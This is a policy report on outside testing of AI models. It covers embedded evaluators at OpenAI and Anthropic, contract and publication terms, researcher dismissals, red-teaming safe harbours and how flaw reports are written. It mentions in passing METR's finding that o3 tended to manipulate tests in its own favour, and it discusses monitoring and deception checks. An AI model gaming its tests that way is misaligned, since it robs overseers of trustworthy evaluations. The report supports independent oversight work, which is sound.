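| Goodfire | Problems that appear in a model's internals during training | Model internals, using its own analysis software |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
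| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot will last six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff and will decide whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

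OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

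Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The publication ban weakens the public benefit of early access, because ordinary pre-launch testing does not reach internal models.

Critics also object to limits on contact with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

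Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short but welcomes the pilots, which OpenAI was not obliged to run. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". The pilots could still produce valuable results, since a team studying one training run closely does not need to read every message in the company. The limits matter more for problems that no one thought to include in the scope.

### Cost, security and closeness

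Like other forms of deep access, embedded assessments take up the time of the developer's staff, and they also take up the evaluators' time. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified to do the work, so those that are may have to take people away from pre-release testing. They expect the benefits to substantially outweigh these burdens, but they had only two pilots to draw on and did not measure this.

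Security is one objection to having testers work inside a company, since they may overhear conversations or see systems outside their assignment. Charnock and colleagues suggest limits on what evaluators can take away and a waiting period before they join a competitor. But remote testing also has risks. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information. The first theft could have been much worse if METR's systems had held a password for an unreleased model. Working on the developer's machines reduces this danger.

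The hardest objection to answer is that embedded evaluators may become too close to the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence and staff to restrain Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. A bank, by comparison, cannot withdraw its examiner's legal powers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

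Social ties might soften an evaluator's judgement of an ambiguous risk. They matter less when the evaluator finds a flaw that the company can reproduce, as METR did in Anthropic's monitoring. Nor did closeness prevent METR from publishing something awkward, since its November assessment attracted calls for new regulation. But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic can still decide what to do after METR warns the public.

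Money can tie evaluators more closely to the company they evaluate. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially independent of it. Yet Constantin reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic has acknowledged that funding for evaluation should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist.

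### Could university researchers do this work?

Academics could bring useful independence to these posts, because a professor with a permanent university salary has less to lose than a small evaluation company if a developer ends the arrangement. But academics would find it difficult to be available when the developer needs them.

Apollo's four months at OpenAI are about the length of a university semester. A professor on sabbatical could manage that, but one who teaches every week could do so only if the company's office were nearby and the post were part-time. Short tests can be just as difficult for academics when they start with little warning. Anthropic described its arrangements for outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice", and Apollo's first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 arrived on a Saturday. Full-time evaluators can rearrange their work at short notice more easily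 than lecturers with classes to teach.

Academics also have to publish, and a doctoral student could spend months studying an internal model and have no right to publish the results. Redactions might also prevent a paper's reviewers from checking its evidence. Waiting periods before joining a competitor would be hardest on junior researchers, who may need a job at an AI company soon after finishing their degrees. Senior academics can take these risks more easily, but they also have the most teaching and administrative work.

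Universities could make participation easier by counting confidential assessments as research in promotion decisions. An academic could also join a specialist organisation's team for a few months, while its permanent staff handled the agreement with the developer and continued the work afterwards. This would suit continuous assessment better than a team made up only of visitors, who would each need time to learn the company's systems.

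Academics can do some useful work without a post inside the company, such as the methodology review for gpt-oss, which took several weeks. For most academics with a full teaching load, a review like that would be more realistic during the summer than an embedded post.

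## Who controls the testers' work: pay, secrecy and publication

Academics usually sign a contract before testing an unreleased model, whether they work in their own offices or at the company. Their independence depends largely on the contract's terms. Five questions help assess that independence: who selects the testers, who pays them, who decides what they test, who owns the results, and who decides whether to publish them.

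A tester can be external and still lack independence in all five respects. Suppose a developer picks a chemist from its list of experts, pays her by the hour and gives her 20 scenarios to try. The company owns her notes, and she needs its permission to publish. If she gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, none of this weakens her finding. Her lack of independence matters more if she reports no problems, because readers then have to trust that the company asked her about the right risks and would have let her speak if she had found something.

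The Spanish team that tested o3-mini had more freedom. OpenAI chose it from the applicants to its early-access programme, but the researchers used their own tool and published what they found. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot at OpenAI and has editorial control over its report. However, it still relies on OpenAI for access to the model, and OpenAI covers the computing costs, supplies the equipment and screens the staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

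Developers want to keep some of these decisions. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It also says outsiders add "methodological independence", but that independence covers only how they test.

### What OpenAI's contracts contain

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside groups that assess models before release. It calls the excerpts illustrative, and individual red teamers may sign different agreements. The excerpts seem to come from more than one contract, since two refer to the tester as a "Supplier" and the third mentions a "Researcher".

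The non-disclosure clause in the Supplier excerpts defines confidential information broadly, to include what testers learn about OpenAI's business and technology, the work they produce, and the terms of the agreement itself. Testers may use this information only to perform their services for OpenAI. The clause exempts information that is already public, that testers already had, or that they rightfully received from someone else. Because the terms are confidential, testers can't tell readers how much freedom they had unless OpenAI agrees. Publishing the excerpts partly solved this problem.

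Under a second clause, the tester "retains, or OpenAI licenses back" the right to use the work for research, teaching and academic papers. The words "licenses back" imply that under some agreements OpenAI owns the work and gives the tester permission to use it. The use must be non-commercial and must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before "any publication or disclosure".

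One of the two clauses makes the tester's own work confidential, and the other forbids disclosing confidential information without permission, so a tester bound by both can publish nothing unless OpenAI consents. OpenAI often has consented. It points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that appeared after it had reviewed them for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The confidentiality review has a fairly clear purpose, but the accuracy review gives the company more discretion, because its staff may sincerely believe that a harsh interpretation of the evidence is a mistake. The published wording sets no deadline for OpenAI's reply and provides no appeal.

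Everything a tester discovers by using a non-public OpenAI model is confidential. OpenAI counts a model as non-public if it has not released that version by the proposed publication date, and the definition includes "versions and snapshots". Read strictly, this keeps a result from an early checkpoint confidential even after OpenAI releases a later version of the same model. On this reading, METR would have needed permission to publish its results from an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, however long it waited.

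The Researcher excerpt is less restrictive. Its duty of secrecy ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. It also lets researchers publish non-commercial work on a publicly available version without OpenAI's approval. A professor offered one of these contracts should check which wording it uses before agreeing to anything else.

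### A fault in a model that never comes out

Suppose a professor of pharmacology tests a checkpoint in March 2026 and finds that it often recommends a fatal combination of drugs. OpenAI abandons the checkpoint for unrelated reasons and releases a different version in May. The professor can report the fault to OpenAI immediately, but telling anyone else is harder.

Under the Supplier wording, the checkpoint remains a non-public model permanently. The professor needs OpenAI's written permission to publish, and the excerpts give no date when that requirement ends. Under the Researcher wording, the professor could publish without consent from March 2028, unless the information is a trade secret. In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Details of how OpenAI trained the checkpoint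 could well qualify. The mere fact that it gave deadly advice is much less likely to, but a professor would want a lawyer, and preferably the university's support, before relying on that distinction.

The professor might look for the same fault in the version that OpenAI released. The Researcher wording allows publication of whatever this test shows. Under the Supplier wording, OpenAI could object that the professor had used confidential knowledge to decide where to look. A colleague with an ordinary customer account could find the fault and publish it, but the professor could not suggest looking for it. If the colleague published it without such a suggestion, or if OpenAI described it in a system card, the information would be public and the professor could discuss it. The Researcher excerpt also permits disclosures required by law or a court order, such as a response to a subpoena, but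 this would not cover a professor's own decision to warn doctors.

These rules are strictest for unreleased models, where publication is often least dangerous because nobody outside the company can exploit a fault in a model they cannot use. OpenAI would have good reasons to withhold details that might reveal its training methods or help people attack a released model with the same weakness. But these reasons hardly justify permanent silence about what kind of fault it was, how often it appeared and whether the released version has it too. Other developers could use a one-paragraph description to check their own models. A contract could allow researchers to publish this after a fixed period and keep the prompts and technical details secret for longer.

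### How this fits with university rules

Many research universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor veto publication. They commonly accept a delay, often of 30 to 90 days, so that the sponsor can apply for a patent or ask for confidential information to be removed. OpenAI's stated reasons for review fit this practice, but a requirement for written approval with no deadline does not. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, also advises authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their freedom to publish.

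A professor can sign as a private consultant instead, and many universities permit a limited amount of this work. The university's publication policy then usually offers no protection, and the professor may not be allowed to involve students or use university equipment. This arrangement suits a few days of expert advice but is a poor fit for a research project.

Students face the greatest difficulty. A university normally places a doctoral thesis in a public library. It can delay public access, often for a year or two, but it can't award the degree until examiners have read the work. OpenAI's clause requires approval before any disclosure, which on its face includes sending a draft to an examiner. A cautious supervisor would have the student build the thesis on publicly available models and treat work on an unreleased model as an optional chapter.

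Ethics committees review research on people, so a team that only sends prompts to a model may not need their approval. It will need approval if it recruits students or patients as testers and studies their reactions, as the researchers in South Korea did. A committee may ask who is paying for the study and who will control the data. If the contract's terms are secret, the professor may need the developer's permission to answer. Committees focus on risks to participants, so they offer little help in deciding whether publishing a dangerous answer would harm the public.

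### OpenAI's September 2026 principles

On 22 September 2026, ten days after Sam Altman promised outside evaluators desks and badges, OpenAI published a document on how it wants them to work. Lama Ahmad, who was lead author on the company's 2024 paper on external red teaming, wrote the document. Constantin reports that it lists four areas for assessment and seven principles.

The first area is the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. It consists of safety claims, which are specific, testable statements about a model. For example, a company might claim that a model's safeguards stop novices from getting useful help with a biological weapon, and state the conditions under which this holds. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports such claims, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether the training rewards deception.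 Another area is the model's safeguards, which assessors would attack with grey-box access.

OpenAI proposes the subjects to be assessed, but wrote that assessors should "reach their own conclusions about the effectiveness of our safeguards". It also expects several assessors to take different parts of a safety case according to their expertise, which is sensible because few groups understand both virology and computer security. But each group could approve its own part without anyone outside the company judging whether the whole argument is convincing.

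Under the principles, developers get time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and they may request redactions. The right to request redactions is weaker on paper than the right of approval in the 2025 excerpts, but how much weaker depends on what happens when the assessor refuses. In the Transluce pilot, disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

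Delaying publication is easy to defend when attackers could use a flaw, but that reason doesn't apply to a finding that a safety case has too little evidence. Attackers gain nothing from such a finding, and customers may want to know it before they rely on the model. A good agreement would treat the two kinds of finding differently and set a date after which the assessor can publish even if the company has not finished its repairs.

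### Rules that evaluators set for themselves

Evaluators have begun to publish their own terms. AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum released in December 2025, bars developers from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose relevant conflicts of interest. In September 2026 the Forum added an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, whose signatories include professors at Berkeley, Princeton, Stanford and Cambridge. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published principles that go further.

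| Terms | Money | Control of the report | What the developer can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 Supplier excerpts | OpenAI offers payment or free use of its models, whatever the results | The tester writes it and OpenAI must approve it | Anything confidential, including the tester's own results |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing | Transluce | All results on internal-only models; it can also request removal of non-public information |
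| SecureBio's principles | Some developers cover the costs, and SecureBio discloses this | SecureBio | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | No reward tied to findings, and no other significant business with the developer | The evaluator | Only what protects intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a time-limited process |

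The largest difference is in the last column. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an evaluator learns inside the company. The Forum's letter would allow removals only for a short list of reasons. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, as Transluce's *Governance* page notes, so it accepted looser terms than its own group recommends. It may have judged that a first look at OpenAI's internal tests was worth the compromise, and it has promised to report the conditions it worked under.

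Anthropic's terms for METR have also varied, from a possible veto over one review to a right only to redact a later assessment.

SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate, so that its findings aren't taken out of context. A developer that writes the only public summary can quote a reassuring sentence and omit the warning that followed it. SecureBio also keeps some of its test questions private and gives developers only overall scores, so that they cannot train models on the answers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements give developers' secrets too little protection and evaluators' secrets even less.

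*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the AEF-1 checklist for covering evaluators who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, but not those who left such a job last month or are considering an offer. METR disclosed that one member of its team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could still correctly answer no to the checklist's question about employment. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months.

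Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under test but does not expressly forbid control by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart associations go beyond disclosure when they write medical guidelines. Panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer may discuss the affected recommendations but may not vote on them.

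These examples show gaps in the rules, but not that a tie changed a result. Asking about employment over the previous four years and any current job talks would easily close the employment gap. Barring everyone with such ties would do more harm, because the field is small and many of the people who understand a developer's systems have worked for a developer.

### Is paid and approved testing weak evidence?

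The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Testers who depend on a developer may look less hard or soften what they write, and the developer may suppress findings it dislikes. The public would then see misleading results with respected names attached.

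OpenAI says that payment never depends on what a tester finds, a condition that SecureBio and the AI Evaluator Forum also insist on. This removes the most obvious incentive to skew findings. Companies pay for many trusted checks on themselves, including audits of their accounts, and Brundage (2026) finds that those accounts still receive more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI systems do. But auditors have legal duties and professional standards that nobody has yet imposed on red teamers.

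Even with a fixed fee, an evaluator who embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address the pressure this creates. Refusing payment does not remove it, because an unpaid academic may want early access even more than a fee. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Promised access to the next two or three models would also help, because a developer could not withdraw it over one bad result.

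Control over publication can mislead readers even when every tester is honest. Suppose ten teams test a model, and three find serious faults. The developer approves all seven clean reports but only one of the three critical ones. Readers see eight reports, one of them critical:

1 ÷ 8 = 12.5%, compared with 3 ÷ 10 = 30% of the tests.

In a hypothetical case, leaving unfavourable reports unpublished makes serious faults look less than half as common as they are, even though no tester takes a bribe or softens a finding. Some unwelcome findings do get out, such as METR's report that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, but readers cannot tell how many others remain unpublished. Developers could address this with little effort by listing every outside test they commission when it begins, as medical researchers register clinical trials. Readers could then see which reports were missing.

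The second defence of the present system is that secrecy protects the public. A report that explains how to get a model's help with a dangerous virus could do more harm than the flaw it describes, at least until someone fixes the flaw. Even advocates of openness accept this. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says evaluators should maximise transparency by default, but according to UK AISI, the paper also accepts withholding hazardous datasets and details of successful attacks.

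The risk of helping someone make a weapon is a reason to remove dangerous details from published work, and somebody other than the developer can decide which details to remove. SecureBio decides what to leave out by consulting either a list of biological topics that models should refuse or people from universities, civil society and government. It also tells readers whether the omissions affect its conclusions. OpenAI's definition of confidential information also covers the company's finances and the terms of the contract, which would not help anyone make a weapon.

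The third defence of payment is fairness. If independence meant working without pay, poorer universities often could not take part alongside rich ones, because weeks of manual testing cost a laboratory somebody's salary as well as any computing. A campaign staffed by volunteers would probably have fewer people who speak Khmer or know how caste prejudice appears in a job reference. Banning payment would therefore be a mistake. A pooled fund would be better than a direct fee, but until one exists, a fixed and disclosed fee does less damage than losing those testers.

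Control over publication deserves more attention than pay when judging testers' independence, because a paid tester with a firm right to publish can tell the public about a fault, while an unpaid tester who needs permission may not be able to.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain them further.

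The researchers dispute this account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also fear that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety.

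Neither side has published the messages, so outsiders cannot tell whether Korbak shared something he should have withheld. A company can legitimately punish a serious leak, even one to an evaluator it invited. But employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator are safest saying very little. If the company and the evaluator agreed on written rules before the work started, a breach would be easier to prove, and employees could talk honestly with less risk.

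## Academics who test without an invitation

An uninvited researcher signs no research contract with the developer. She picks her own question, needs nobody's approval to publish, and can discuss what she learns with anyone. But to use the model, she has to accept the same terms of service as every other customer, and those terms may forbid her test.

An academic who tests without an invitation usually starts after release, with public access only. One advantage is that she tests the product people use, whereas an invited tester may spend weeks on a checkpoint that is never released. But she gets no helpful-only version, she pays for her own prompts, and the company may change the model halfway through her study. When a prompt gets no answer, she often can't tell whether a filter blocked it, the model refused, or the app cut the answer off.

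Models with downloadable weights avoid some of these problems, because a researcher can run them on her own computer, where nobody can update the model or close her account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) observed that most independent testing concentrated on Meta's downloadable models and on OpenAI's, which were powerful, popular and easy to reach. But findings about a downloadable model may not hold for a closed one.

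### Forbidden tests and closed accounts

Usage policies generally ban attempts to make a model produce hate speech, instructions for self-harm and similar material. Red teamers make these same attempts, and in the company's monitoring software their activity looks much like that of someone who wants the material for its own sake.

By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. In the case they describe, an artist's tests showed that Midjourney, an image generator, could reproduce copyrighted material, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars on several paid accounts that Midjourney didn't refund, and bans on credit cards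 and email addresses made it hard to open new ones.

Such suspensions seem to have been uncommon, but they can still deter people, because a laboratory that loses its account may also lose its unrelated projects. In informal discussions, researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they waited to see what others got away with, or chose milder subjects. Most of these researchers had gone ahead with safety research, so the discussions show that some were deterred but not how many others gave up.

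Researchers also worry about lawsuits. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who bypass digital locks on copyrighted works. Neither law clearly covers red teaming. In 2021, the US Supreme Court held that a person with legitimate access to a database does not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by using it for an improper purpose. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) say that prompting a model through one's own account is arguably just a breach of contract, but that the law is unclear enough to discourage research.

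### Research access programmes

Some developers let academics apply for free or subsidised use of their released models. Harrington and Vermeulen's review, which the Mozilla Foundation supported, compared these programmes in 2024. OpenAI took four to six weeks to process applications and did not reply to unsuccessful applicants. Anthropic reviewed applications monthly and gave $1,000 in credits for safety and alignment research. Cohere offered grants to researchers who planned a peer-reviewed publication. Google and Midjourney had no such programme.

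Researchers in the United States could also apply through a government pilot, the National AI Research Resource. OpenAI donated up to $1.25 million in credits to the pilot, including $1 million for work on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic supported ten researchers, but only for projects related to climate change, and it excluded research on its own model, Claude.

Anthropic's free credits came with no exemption from its usage policy, so a researcher could win a grant to study the model's safety and then lose her account for testing it. A public red-teaming event at DEF CON in 2023 had shown that companies could protect testers from this. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere gave its 2,244 participants special access that would not lead to bans.

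*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. Five of them, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer, disclosed that they gave credits to outside researchers. For Google, this was an improvement on 2024. The index measures only disclosure, so OpenAI's absence from this group does not show that it had stopped helping researchers. In January 2026, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that researchers could apply to an OpenAI programme on safety and misuse.

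These programmes make research cheaper, but the company still chooses whom to help. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing an OpenAI employee improved an applicant's chances. An academic whose work might embarrass the company has reason to want protection that doesn't depend on its approval.

### Two promises

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily promise a legal safe harbour and a technical safe harbour to anyone who tests in good faith and follows published rules.

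Under the legal promise, the company would not sue the researcher or threaten to sue. It would treat the research as authorised under the computer fraud law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the test. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would say that she had acted in good faith.

Under the technical promise, which covers accounts, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers, and would not restrict a study on the grounds that it might harm the company's interests. It would also offer a transparent appeal against suspensions and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

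In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules cover, avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across someone else's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

The promises would mean little if the company alone could decide who had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that right in their 2024 policies on security research. Under the proposal, a researcher accused of breaking the rules could defend her conduct in court. To protect researchers' accounts from suspension, a university or another trusted body could approve them in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Otherwise, the company would handle appeals after a suspension, ideally with independent review.

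Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a released chatbot encourages self-harm more readily in Welsh than in English. She writes 2,000 prompts in each language. On the third day of testing, the company's software detects a stream of forbidden requests and closes her account, which her students also use.

The legal promise alone protects her from a lawsuit by the company, but her study is over. If the company has also made the technical promise, she can appeal and show a reviewer her research plan and prompts. The reviewer finds that she followed the rules, and the company restores her account. She finishes the test, reports 60 harmful answers in Welsh, and publishes after 90 days even if the company dislikes the conclusion.

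If she had posted the most effective prompts online on the first day, she would have lost both protections. Even when a researcher behaves responsibly, a company can waive only its own claims. It can't authorise a crime, and in some countries generating certain images is illegal whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to provide separate guidance and, where appropriate, protection for research that involves illegal content.

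### Could criminals claim the same protection?

A fraudster could also call himself a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, judged afterwards. The company could still sue a fraudster who used the model to rob people or who never reported the flaw he found.

This is a good answer for lawsuits, which happen after the event anyway, but it is less convincing for account suspensions. If a model is giving someone useful help with a biological weapon, the company has to act before it knows who is asking, and a later ruling can't undo that help. Longpre and colleagues accept that distinguishing researchers from malicious users is the main difficulty with the technical promise.

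The company could keep its power to suspend accounts immediately, as long as it heard appeals quickly. For the most dangerous subjects, it could require approval in advance. The psychologist might lose a few days, but a criminal would gain little, since he would have to explain himself to a reviewer when he appealed. The present rules deter the psychologist more than the criminal, who has less reason to care about breaking a contract.

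### The copyright exemption request

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions to Section 1201. In the round that ended in 2024, supporters requested one for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems. The request included research on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

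The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research on 25 October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, accepted that trustworthy AI was important but found that the researchers' problems came from the platforms' control over access, not from Section 1201. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes her colleague Suzy Wilson as saying that the decision was not a judgement on the research itself.

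The refusal did researchers less harm than it might seem. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the Office also clarified that common AI research techniques do not, on their own, violate Section 1201. Perlmutter also had a point about the source of the problem, because an exemption would have removed one ground for a lawsuit, but the company could still have closed the psychologist's account.

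### Safe harbours since 2024

After reading an early draft by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the researchers found the scope somewhat ambiguous. According to Longpre and colleagues' post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Cohere already allowed deliberate stress testing but made no explicit legal promise.

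Later terms differ in whom and what they protect. IBM (2025) adopted a safe harbour policy that defines good-faith research as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". That definition clearly covers a stolen password but may not cover a chatbot's bad advice in Welsh.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* comes closest to combining the two promises. Signatories agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators for testing a released model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days (about six weeks), compared with the usual 90 days. But the promise comes with the free access that signatories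 give to evaluators they have selected, so a researcher whose application fails can't rely on it.

HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It covers testing for unwanted outputs and ways around safeguards, while a separate HackerOne safe harbour covers ordinary security flaws. An organisation that adopts it agrees not to sue, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if others bring claims over authorised work. In its guidance, HackerOne also tells adopters not to decide alone what counts as good faith and not to withdraw protection retroactively.

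| Terms | Who is protected | Lawsuits | Accounts | Who judges good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Anyone who follows the rules | No legal action by the company | Reasonable efforts not to penalise, with appeals | Not the company alone |
| EU Code | Independent evaluators the company has selected | No legal retaliation | No technical retaliation | Not specified, but the conditions are listed |
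| HackerOne's safe harbour | Good-faith researchers testing an adopter's AI systems | No legal action by the adopter | Limited exemptions from terms of service | Adopter and researcher together, then accepted best practice |

HackerOne's safe harbour is the most useful of the adopted terms for uninvited academics, because it does not require them to be selected first. However, each organisation has to opt in, and HackerOne named no adopters at launch. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers do not have to adopt the safe harbour. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's own policy covered testing done solely to identify a reportable vulnerability and asked researchers to coordinate publication timing with the company.

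Protection was still patchy at the start of 2026. In the 2025 transparency index, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on every measure of monitoring after release, including whether they disclosed a policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) was still calling for both kinds of safe harbour that January, and noted that developers could offer much of this protection by contract without waiting for legislation.

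### Faults that carry over to the next model

Uninvited testers can't delay the launch of a model they first see on launch day, but they can affect the next one. Developers often reuse training data, methods and filters, so a weakness may carry over. If the psychologist reports the 60 harmful answers she got while the next model is still in development, the company can run her prompts on a checkpoint and fix the weakness before release. Invited testers can also use her published results to test the checkpoint.

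The repeat tests after the healthcare workshop showed that some faults do not persist. If a developer trained the new model on the psychologist's published prompts, the training might fix only the answers to those prompts, so she would be wise to keep some prompts private and try them after the next launch.

Longpre and colleagues list many flaws that outsiders found in released models, including weaknesses in less widely used languages. Their list is good evidence that uninvited researchers find real problems, but it does not show that any particular flaw persisted in a later model or changed that model's launch.

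The EU Code provides a more formal route. Signatories must keep gathering evidence about a model after release, and may have to restrict or withdraw it if the risk is no longer acceptable. If an uninvited researcher finds a serious danger in an older model, it would also be much harder for signatories to exempt a new model from outside testing by arguing that it is no riskier than the old one.

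## How an observation becomes a reported finding

A tester who gets a strange answer from a model has made an observation. It becomes a finding when she documents the behaviour, judges it to be a problem and gives evidence for that judgement. If she kept no copy of the answer, she has only an anecdote, even if her memory is accurate.

A finding is someone's claim to have found a flaw, and the claim can be wrong. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can exist before anyone notices it.

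### A report about museum opening hours

Suppose a university librarian is testing how well a model answers questions about documents. She gives it a museum leaflet that reads "Open daily except the first Monday of each month" and asks whether the museum is open on Monday 7 December 2026. The model answers yes, but 7 December is the first Monday of the month, so the museum is closed.

This could be a fluke, so she asks the same question 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The model gets it wrong 12 times:

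12 ÷ 50 = 24%.

With so few runs, the true rate for this question could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Her report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full leaflet and the question, word for word |
| Answer | "Yes, the museum is open that day." Correct answer: closed |
| Model | Name and exact version, reached through the API from the UK |
| Settings | Default reasoning effort, no system prompt, web search off |
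| Date of test | 1 December 2026 |
| Recurrence | 12 wrong answers in 50 runs of one question |
| Possible harm | A wasted journey |
| Severity | Low |
| Reason for rating | The mistake costs an afternoon, though the same mistake about a clinic could delay treatment |
| Evidence | All 50 conversations, including the 38 correct answers |

Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the user reached it and, because laws differ between places, where the user was. A name like "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, which people can use through a website, an API or another company's product. Yet most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. If the librarian gave only the name, the company might test a different version and see nothing wrong.

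Her 24% applies to one question about one leaflet. To learn about leaflets in general, she could collect 40 from different places and ask about each one five times. If 18 of the 200 answers were wrong, the error rate would be 9%. If 15 of those 18 came from three leaflets, telling the developer which wording leads to wrong answers would be more useful than reporting the overall rate.

### How serious is it?

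According to Ahmad and colleagues, testers often rate severity as low, medium or high, or on a numbered scale. Their reasons matter too. Two people might both write "high", one because a fault would affect millions of users slightly and the other because it could kill a few people. Academics consulted about FLARE-AI wanted ratings to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society.

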